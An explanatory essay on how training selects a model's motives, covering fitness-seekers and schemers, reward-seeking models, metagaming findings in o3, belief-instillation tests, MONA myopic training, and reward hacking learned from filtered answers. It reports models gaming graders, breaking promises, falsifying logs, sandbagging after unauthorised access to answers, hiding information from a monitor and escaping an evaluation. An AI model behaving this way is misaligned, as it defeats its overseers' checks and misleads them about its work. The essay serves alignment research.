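In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model, a general account of how training shapes a model's motives. On this account, a model's actions come from cognitive patterns, such as a wish to see the tests pass or a tendency to work out what a grader will check. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. To predict which patterns will drive a model after training, Mallen and Shlegeris ask which ones lead to actions that cause the patterns themselves to be selected.

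### A filter selects motives too

Suppose a language model reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts at a set of programming problems, and passes 90% of the time when it does and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Out of 10,000 attempts, it passes 90 in which it reasons about the grader and 5,940 in which it doesn't. A model that copies these 6,030 passing attempts exactly will reason about the grader about 1.5% of the time.

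The model's reasoning is part of the text it writes, so starting to reason about the grader is an action. Its Q is 0.9 in a state where V is 0.603. Under the Q/V formula, one exact round multiplies that action's share by 0.9/0.603, or about 1.5.

A trainer who selects attempts only for passing can strengthen a pattern in the model's behavior without knowing it exists, even if the pattern doesn't cause the success. For example, if the model tends to think about the grader in the same attempts in which it tests its code carefully, training on the passing attempts strengthens both habits.

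If the success rates stayed at 90% and 60%, each round would multiply the odds of reasoning about the grader by 1.5. The share of attempts that do so would reach 47% after 11 rounds and 57% after 12. But training also makes the model better at the problems. If the model works alone and the checker is consistent, one exact round makes every attempt succeed. Reasoning about the grader then gives no advantage, so its share stays at 1.5%. If each round instead halved the failure rate of both kinds of attempt, the share would level off at about 2.1%.

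How far the pattern spreads therefore depends on how long it outperforms the alternatives. A trainer prolongs this advantage by continually adding new kinds of problems that the model has not yet learned to do well on without thinking about the grader.

### Different motives with the same reward

Several motives can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen describes three families of motives that could all do about as well as possible in training:

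- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection, such as a high score. "Fitness" has its biological sense of success at being selected.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal, and try to be selected because this will give them the power to pursue it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives that together produce the selected behaviour, such as a liking for tidy code combined with a habit of hard-coding an answer when a test looks wrong.

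All three can write the same code in training, but they may behave differently once the model is in use. A schemer might disable oversight, and a kludge would probably keep its old habits.

Since reward does not separate these families, some other factor must determine which one training produces. Mallen suggests simplicity as one possibility. A single goal that applies to every task gets strengthened on every task, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers. But a schemer must also reason that fitness is only a means to its real goal. Training never requires this reasoning, so it may fade and leave a fitness-seeker. This is an argument about plausibility, and Mallen says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

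The essay's main purpose is to widen the category of reward-seeker. The usual reward-seeker wants a high score for the whole episode, but a model could also want a high return for its current action alone. REINFORCE strengthens an action according to the return that follows it, so this second motive fits the update at least as closely as the first. When the only reward comes at the end, both motives lead to the same behaviour, so neither policy gradients nor filtered imitation favours one over the other. The behaviour differs if the trainer adds a separate approval score to each action's own return. Only an agent that cares about the total would then use its first action to win more approval for its second.

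A third kind of fitness-seeker, the influence-seeker, wants influence over the model's behaviour in deployment, even if that means getting less reward. Mallen illustrates the difference with what he calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer the model control of its own reward in an isolated system. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum, but an influence-seeker would decline because accepting might lead the developers to replace it. If developers keep training until they no longer notice reward-seeking, they could select for influence-seekers, which are harder to notice.

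Mallen has since acknowledged important gaps in the behavioural selection model. It leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which he thinks might be the main cause of the motives the AI ends up with. It also barely covers the particular paths by which a motive could arise in training. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than natural selection, so AI systems that share memories and messages might likewise develop new motives after training. He writes in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that the misbehaviour of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking but is still somewhat incoherent.

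### How starting shares decide between equals

When two motives earn the same reward, the outcome can depend on which was more common before training. Suppose that 6% of a model's attempts come from a wish to help the user and 4% from a wish to score well, and that these attempts always succeed while the other 90% always fail. One exact round of filtered imitation removes the failures, so 60% of attempts now come from the wish to help and 40% from the wish to score well. Further rounds don't change these shares because every attempt now succeeds.

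The policy gradient does not preserve this ratio. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a model that chooses among fixed patterns of behaviour, each with one adjustable number η that sets its share w through a softmax. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward, each number changes at the rate

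$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where r is the pattern's own average reward and r̄ is the average over all attempts. Patterns with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. Among patterns that share the highest reward, the factor w gives the more common one a larger push, so its lead keeps growing.

| Success rate | Wish to help, policy gradient | Wish to score well, policy gradient |
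|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 90% | 73% | 17% |
| 99% | 91% | 8% |

*Share of attempts that come from each motive as the success rate rises.*

Filtered imitation preserves the ratio only if the trainer fits each batch of successes completely. A trainer who takes one small step on the successes and then collects a new batch follows the policy gradient, as Russo's lemma implies, and so will also amplify the more common motive. The exact amounts also depend on the assumption that each motive has its own adjustable number, which greatly simplifies a neural network.

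Chance also matters. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), researchers at the AI safety group Geodesic simulated training runs in which two equally rewarded actions began with equal probabilities. Different runs ended with very different mixtures, because whichever action the early samples favoured kept its lead. Large batches and small steps reduced this effect. The researchers also simulated an aligned and a misaligned motive that behave identically in training. Success rates during training looked the same whichever motive was more common at the start, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive did well in new situations.

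Barzdukas and colleagues produced the effect in a small language model. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the A questions alone, rewarding only correct answers, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions, although the two sets were identical apart from the label.

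The model still had the ability to answer B questions, since the base model could already answer questions of this kind. Reinforcement learning had changed how often each character appeared, and the refusals were part of Alice's behavior. The experiment shows that reward can select among existing patterns and also make the unrewarded features of the selected pattern more common. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because Barzdukas and colleagues built the two patterns into the model.

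### When reasoning about reward could take over

If reward-seeking starts out rare, it needs an advantage over other motives to become common. *Physics of RL* (2026) proposes a simple mathematical model of when it will have one. It divides the attempts in each training environment into those that reason about reward and those that don't, and writes the expected reward as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,g + (1-p)\,h$$

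The share of attempts that reason about reward is p, and their average reward, g, is called the "reward-seeking skill". The average reward of the other attempts, h, is called the "local skill" because those attempts rely on habits that work in one environment and may be useless elsewhere. The difference g − h is the skill gap. In the programming example, g was 0.9, h was 0.6 and p was 0.01.

Unlike that example, this model lets both skills improve. Each of p, g and h is a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) of one adjustable number, which we can call z, x and y. Following the gradient of the expected reward then gives

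$$\dot z = p(1-p)(g-h), \qquad \dot x = k_g\, p\, g(1-g), \qquad \dot y = k_h\,(1-p)\,h(1-h)$$

In the first equation, reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as the skill gap is positive. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model practises it. The constants k, called "learnabilities", set how quickly a skill improves with practice. Rare reward-seeking is therefore at a disadvantage, both because its share grows slowly and because the local skill gets nearly all the practice.

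For simplicity, suppose g stays at 0.9 while h rises from 0.6 with a learnability of 1. In a single environment, the share of attempts that reason about reward rises only from 1.00% to 1.01% before the local skill catches up and reasoning about reward loses its advantage.

Transfer between environments can change the result. Reasoning about what the grader rewards might be useful in many environments, so learning to do it in one could make it more common in the others. If this tendency transfers completely and the local skills do not transfer at all, training on N environments makes it grow N times as fast. In the simplified case, with about 87 environments, reasoning about reward reaches half of all attempts before the local skill catches up. If it starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, this takes about 850 environments. A motive that starts out ten times rarer therefore requires roughly ten times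 as many environments, which matches the nearly straight line that *Physics of RL* finds on a logarithmic plot.

*Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The prediction held in simulations where the environments differed and transfer was weaker between dissimilar ones. It assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average at the start and transfers at least as well as local skills do. In the simplified case, if local skills transferred as completely as reasoning about reward, the number of environments would cancel out and variety would make no difference.

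Variety had a different effect in CoinRun, where varying the coin's position a little made the agent pursue the coin. The coin was no longer always at the end of the level, so only getting the coin still earned reward every time. No amount of variety can separate reward from itself, so a model that correctly works out what each environment rewards can do well in all of them.

The post lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that transfer between environments adds up linearly, and that improving a local skill does not help attempts that reason about reward. The last assumption probably makes reward-seeking look less likely than it is, since a model that reasons about the grader still has to write the code. To test its assumptions and predictions, the post proposes training small language models in which researchers can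 set the skill gap and measure the transfer directly.

One reader of the post wanted the model to include how hard skills are to acquire. This could favour reward-seeking if one general skill is easier to acquire than the many local ones it replaces. It could also count against reward-seeking if reasoning about reward only works on top of the skills that each environment requires anyway, because training might then improve those skills instead. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely, so wide transfer cannot distinguish reward-seeking from other skills. Another reader thought that narrower drives might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn than general reasoning about reward would. Much of this depends on how hard each skill is to learn and how widely it transfers, which nobody has yet measured in a large training run.

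A commenter also questioned the definition of "reward-seeking", asking whether it meant tampering with the reward signal itself or pursuing the score that the designers had specified. The post's author answered that the model covers any reasoning about the grading process that guides the agent's actions, however the agent conceives of reward. The commenter objected that this conflates whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the reward process as something it can influence. An agent could make elaborate plans to raise a score without considering how to change the way the score is calculated. So even if the prediction is correct, we would not know whether the resulting model would tamper with its reward or simply try hard to satisfy the grader.

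### Models that reason about graders

Models have reasoned about reward in real training without being asked to. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published examples in an appendix to their paper on anti-scheming training. The examples came from a version of OpenAI's o3 that had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities but had not yet had any safety training.

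In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed this reasoning through part of the same training run. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model never made this remark on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

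In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It considered which answers would "maximize final reward" and concluded that only the grade for the conversation mattered. The model also developed its own vocabulary, increasingly using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever was assessing it.

On a test about falsifying logs, metagaming became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Incentives also affected the result. In another test, reasoning about evaluation rose during training in a version where the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment, but not in a version where a low score would prevent it.

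This is good evidence that training strengthened a pattern of thought, but weaker evidence that it strengthened a motive. On the test with the safety board, metagaming increased without a lasting change in how often the model misbehaved, and successful reward hacking during training remained very rare. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also say that the model's written reasoning often does not reveal why it acted. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

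Safety training had mixed effects. Between the end of capabilities training and the released model, metagaming on the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts, while falsification and other misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the test where high scores prevent deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight on the log test or only stopped writing such thoughts down.

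Other laboratories and evaluators have reported similar behaviour, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collect several examples:

- Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.
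- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently according to how easily it could exploit them. Suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.
- A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious.
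- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

Some of these findings are stronger evidence of a motive than others. A model can be aware of a grader without caring about its verdict. In the experiment on Fable 5, changing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour, so that representation was helping to produce rewarded actions. But the model may have wanted the reward, or it may have used what it knew about the grader to work out what the task required. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour was clearly directed at the tests, but a habit of looking for hidden tests would explain it just as well as a wish for a high score would. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents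 that had broken out of a security evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Following the hint or the instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an experiment in which a model's instructions conflict with a hint about reward. The prompt asks for one kind of number, but the hint, elsewhere in the prompt, indicates that a different kind will earn reward. The researchers gave this task to an early and a late version of o3 from the capabilities training, and to the released model. The late version followed the hint most often, however they worded the instructions.

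The model did not follow the hint when the researchers relabelled the reward as a cost or a loss, and by the end of the capabilities training it would decode and follow a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. These results do not fit well with a habit of acting on anything conspicuous in the prompt. The model also sometimes followed the hint after the prompt had explained that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted, so misunderstanding the user's wishes is not a sufficient explanation either. It still sometimes followed the hint when warned that a human would review its reasoning, and in some attempts it decided that the warning was a bluff.

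This is stronger evidence of a motive than the transcripts alone, because the model's actions depended on information about reward. It does not show what kind of motive, however. In the comments, one reader argued that only something close to a seeker of reward on the current episode would take such obvious bait, since a schemer or an influence-seeker would avoid giving itself away. One of the researchers replied that a schemer would lose little by taking the reward. The model had not yet been trained to appear aligned, the researcher argued, and such minor misbehaviour rarely leads developers to retrain a model thoroughly. The researcher concluded that nobody could tell which kind of motive the model had.

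### Changing what the model believes is rewarded

A capable model may not believe what a prompt says about reward, or may treat the prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore ran a kind of devaluation test that changed the model's beliefs through further training. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and style guides, that treated certain claims as true.

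They first used trivial choices of programming style. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and another copy learned the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between them:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants comprehensions, users want loops}) - R(\text{grader wants loops, users want comprehensions})$$

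R is how often the model uses comprehensions. The documents have to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference assumed that the others shared it. The researchers also tried to leave out descriptions of how AI models behave, since a model could have imitated those without caring about reward.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tests, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader before that training.

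They then tested four versions of o3 from different stages of its capabilities training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law grew during training, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, so better absorption of documents and greater obedience to any authority don't fully explain the increase.

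Another test involved honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
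| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing changed its behaviour little. The large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. On a second test, about falsifying reports, the late version again responded much more strongly than the early one.

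A fixed habit of keeping or breaking promises cannot explain a 78-percentage-point difference between two copies of the same model. This difference is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model act on its beliefs about what will be rewarded. But it comes from versions of one model without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues measured the effect only on particular tasks. Their definition also does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. And they did not train a comparison model by filtered imitation, so the trend does not show whether it matters how the trainer uses reward.

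Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. They note that this matches Redwood's judgment that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly. Learning only a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, would not explain why a model changed its programming style to suit the grader.

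## Training without credit from later steps

The training methods compared so far all strengthen an action when a later reward follows it, whether through a return, a critic or a filter on whole attempts. Removing this credit for later rewards can show what it contributes. If each action in the key-and-door task were credited only with its immediate reward, the agent would still learn to try the handle, because the door opens at once. But fetching the key earns nothing by itself, so the agent would keep fetching it only half the time. Its success rate would stop at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

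Researchers call this myopic training. It stops the agent from learning to prepare for later steps, whether the preparation is useful, such as fetching the key, or sets up a trick that the trainer doesn't want. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), describes a method meant to keep the useful kind, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It adds an overseer who judges how promising each step looks. If the overseer rates having the key at 0.8 and not having it at 0.2, the agent learns to fetch the key, even though the reward at the door never counts towards that choice.

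### The objective

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's action at step t should maximise the expected return, while in MONA it should maximise only the reward for that step plus the approval:

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + r_t^{\text{approval}}\big]$$

Training without credit from later steps needs only a small change to a policy-gradient method. The trainer splits each attempt into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual update. For a language model, a step is typically a whole message, so credit still passes between the tokens within it.

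The overseer can be a person, another model or a formula, but must not base the approval on what the action led to. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, explain that ordinary training can reinforce an action that helps later even if nobody understands why it helps. With MONA, an action gets credit for later benefits only if the overseer predicted them. Scoring every step does not ensure this, because early steps still get credit for later ones if the trainer adds up the scores over the attempt.

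### A trick in two steps

Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes them. The overseer mainly checks that the tests are correct, so it scores trivial tests almost as highly as thorough ones.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's score for the tests | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the program passes | 50% | 100% |
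| Ordinary return from the first step | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| MONA's reward for the first step | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the model starts out writing trivial tests half the time and thorough tests the other half, the expected REINFORCE update with the ordinary return makes trivial tests more likely. With MONA's reward, the expected update makes thorough tests more likely, but is a quarter as large.

Imitation can also raise or lower the share of thorough tests. If the trainer keeps the attempts in which the program passed, one exact round lowers the share to 33%. If the trainer instead weights the first step by its own score, the share rises to 55%. Whichever update the trainer uses, the trick becomes more common when the first step gets credit for the second.

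If the overseer gave both kinds of test the same score, MONA would neither encourage nor discourage the trick, and the share of each kind would stay the same on average.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which early steps can set up a trick. In the main experiments, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

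In the first task, which resembles the example, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for each programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to show any improvement.

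After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher on the models' own tests, but MONA did better on tests the models had not written.

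In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

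The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way scored well above that without triggering the monitor, because it learned to describe Welsh applicants more favourably than English ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

The monitor's penalty did not cause this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it in the tone of its summaries. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

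To check whether the trick depended on both steps, they also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the copy decided almost as well as the trained model, so slanted summaries alone were enough. Later the trained model did clearly better, which suggests that it had learned to read the hints in its own summaries.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses a grid of 16 squares. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it sees this. The agent can earn 2 by blocking the camera with one box before pushing both into the hole. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that pushes in only one box, and sometimes added random errors to the approval.

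With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead behaved as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With poor approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but at some horizons it could do so without learning to block the camera. The range of safe horizons was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes. A trainer who doesn't know what tricks are possible can't calculate this range in advance.

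MONA also removed the trick from an agent that had started out using it every time, so MONA can't work only by keeping agents from exploring the trick.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the published data to calculate how often agents trained with PPO showed each behaviour. Heath then replaced the exact approval with classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or the trick.

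| Training | Uses the trick | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the original result using its own data, without new training runs. The third row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so with longer training it might learn either to do the task well or to use the trick. Most of his results also come from single runs.

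### What the agent can no longer learn

MONA can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake until they saw how the game developed, so an overseer judging it at the time would probably have disapproved.

The overseer does not have to be able to do the task perfectly, however. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, MONA chooses the action with the highest Q-value under that policy. This does at least as well as the expert in every state, for the same reason that the best StarCraft agents could improve on human players with a single step of policy improvement. If the approval comes from the optimal policy's values, MONA learns an optimal policy.

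The experiments do not show how much performance MONA would lose on an ordinary task. In the loan task, it scored lower than ordinary training, but only because ordinary training used forbidden information. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post asked for tests on tasks that had not been chosen because they allowed tricks. The researchers replied that they had tried more realistic tasks but found it hard to get even ordinary reinforcement learning to work over several steps with language models. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose tricks developers can usually find and correct.

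### When training still rewards influence on the future

MONA assumes that an agent trained only on immediate rewards gains nothing by influencing later ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already tested this assumption. Their agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice:

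| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of 0, the agent was supposed to ignore the next round and defect.

Plain REINFORCE almost always learned to defect. The agent's current action doesn't affect the part of the reward that comes from its previous choice, so that part cancels out on average, as a baseline does.

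Population-based training often led to cooperation instead. This method trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent's own updates still favour defection, but agents that have been cooperating score higher, so the method copies them. Cooperation emerged even when the method compared agents on a single round, since an agent inclined to cooperate now had probably cooperated in the round before. A second REINFORCE process that tuned the agents for total reward also produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one round.

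In three of five runs, Q-learning learned to cooperate in 80 to 90% of rounds, although no outer process was selecting among agents. If both previous choices were equally common, the estimated values would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But Q-learning usually repeats the action with the higher current estimate, so its experience is mostly cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. The estimates then mix the effects of the previous and present choices, and can become nearly equal.

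Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by rotating the agents through copies of the environment, so that a different agent faced the consequences of each choice. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE in most settings. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made a recommender more accurate but also changed the users' interests faster. A recommender can improve its accuracy by making its users easier to predict.

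A developer could undo MONA's restriction in the same way, by training several models with MONA and keeping the one with the highest total score. If one of them happened to write trivial tests, this selection would favour it, even though no update had passed credit from the program back to the tests.

### Foresight that depends on outcomes

The overseer's judgement can also reintroduce credit from later steps. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval score on the outcome of a decision that an untrained model made from the summary. The model being trained learned to slant its summaries again, because slanted summaries led to decisions that scored higher.

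They therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much the approval depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts how useful a step would be if the overseer had to finish the task. Their main experiments let the overseer assume that the agent would finish it, which allows more strategies. Asking a prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score without reporting the trick. Approval depends most on outcomes when the overseer waits for the final reward and calculates the approval from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

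Keeping outcomes out of training creates a different problem. As a commenter on the post noted, the agent might learn actions that impress the overseer but accomplish nothing. One of the researchers replied that later approvals can correct many such mistakes. If an overseer wrongly approves of opening a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, it can approve of going back at the next step. The researcher also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. This answer is convincing for visible mistakes, but less so for mistakes the overseer never notices.

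### Tricks within a step and plans beyond it

MONA still rewards any trick that fits into one step. In the programming task, a model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. This failed to increase its overall reward only because the researchers penalised long programs. An agent also still gains reward by misleading the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are easier to evaluate and can do less damage, so the trainer should make each step small enough to judge. But as steps get shorter, the overseer has to supply more of the agent's planning.

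A policy may also plan over a longer horizon than it was trained on. Language models learn from text by people who plan, so they can follow long plans even if later rewards never reinforced those plans. A model with a long-term goal, such as a schemer, could choose actions that the overseer approves of but that also commit it to pursuing that goal later. Farquhar and colleagues accept this objection, which they trace largely to Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). They reply that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee how a model will behave. A harmful plan could even happen to look best to the overseer at every step, though they consider this much less likely than a harmful plan arising from training that searches for one.

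The Camera Dropbox agent unlearned its trick, but this result is only a partial answer. The agent's approval came from a policy that never blocked the camera, so the detour lowered its score. MONA gives an agent no reason to abandon a plan that doesn't reduce approval at any step, as with the equally scored tests in the two-step example.

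## What a model learns from selected trajectories besides the actions

In an experiment from 2025, a model learned to cheat more often from answers that didn't cheat. In the earlier example, copying the passing attempts also made reasoning about the grader more common, but that reasoning helped the model pass. Filtered imitation, in which a trainer removes every attempt that cheats and has the model copy the rest, may therefore not keep a model from learning to cheat. It might still be a safer way to train if the objector of 2023 was right that fine-tuning on good attempts doesn't teach a model to aim at high reward.

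### Training on honest answers only

Alex Turner had suggested that a model might learn to cheat even if the trainer labelled every outcome correctly. He and two other researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple programming problems. Each problem had a few test cases, one of them incorrect. A correct program fails that test, so a program can pass every test only by making an exception for that input. The researchers counted such exceptions as reward hacking, the usual term for getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

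They first told the model, in a system prompt placed before the user's request, to pass the tests even if this meant making exceptions, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem to find honest ones, then removed any remaining hacks using another language model and by hand, which left 146 answers. They fine-tuned the model on these answers without the system prompt.

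The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. A control model trained on honest answers with the system prompt still in place hacked less often than before, so removing the prompt reversed the effect of the training.

Training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the prompt. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading, because a model that learns to hack when instructed may just be learning to follow instructions. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between the two models trained on honest answers.

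Hidden hacks in the training data could also explain the result. The judging model missed two or three, which the researchers found and removed. But they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model chose between an honest program and one with an exception, so nobody had to judge which answers were hacks. They tested only this one kind of task, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

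### The reasoning in the honest answers

Each training answer contained the model's reasoning as well as its program. The researchers found that 50% of the reasoning passages mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% included an observation that a test was wrong. When a reader asked for typical examples, the researchers sampled ten answers and judged two to be clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

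In one of the suspicious answers, the model noticed that a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding a condition to get around the test, then wrote a correct program. In the other, it planned to return the first of three numbers in some cases to satisfy a wrong test, but wrote a program that correctly returned the largest. Both answers passed the filter because their programs contained no workarounds for the tests.

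A calculation shows how such answers could increase hacking. Suppose the model thinks about how to pass the tests in 10% of attempts without the system prompt and 60% with it, and that it hacks in 40% of the attempts in which it thinks about this and never otherwise. It then hacks in 4% of attempts without the prompt and 24% with it. Out of 100 attempts with the prompt, the filter removes the 24 hacks and keeps 76 honest answers, 36 of which include thoughts about passing the tests.

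| Source of the honest answers | Share that think about passing the tests | Hacking after training, if only this share changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without the prompt | 6% | 2.5% |
| Attempts with the prompt | 47% | 19% |

The last column assumes that the model learns how often to think about the tests but still hacks 40% of the time when it does. If training also lowered this rate, hacking would still increase overall unless the rate fell below about 8%. A model that fitted the training data exactly would never hack, since every example ends honestly. The effect therefore depends on incomplete learning, and one reader expected that much longer training would eventually bring hacking below its original rate.

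Training on the same answers made GPT-4o hack more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hack less. This fits the calculation, since a model that already thought about passing the tests in 90% of attempts would hack 36% of the time, and lowering the 90% to 47% would reduce its hacking to 19%. Every model still hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

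Another explanation is that the filter may remove most answers to problems that invite hacking. On problems that offer little opportunity to hack, talking about hacking may be as close as the model can come to it, so the remaining data could favour a tendency to hack. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because even a problem that invites hacking will often yield an honest answer.

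Several readers proposed training on the programs without the written reasoning. If the reasoning caused the increase, the increase should then disappear. The researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test but had not run it.

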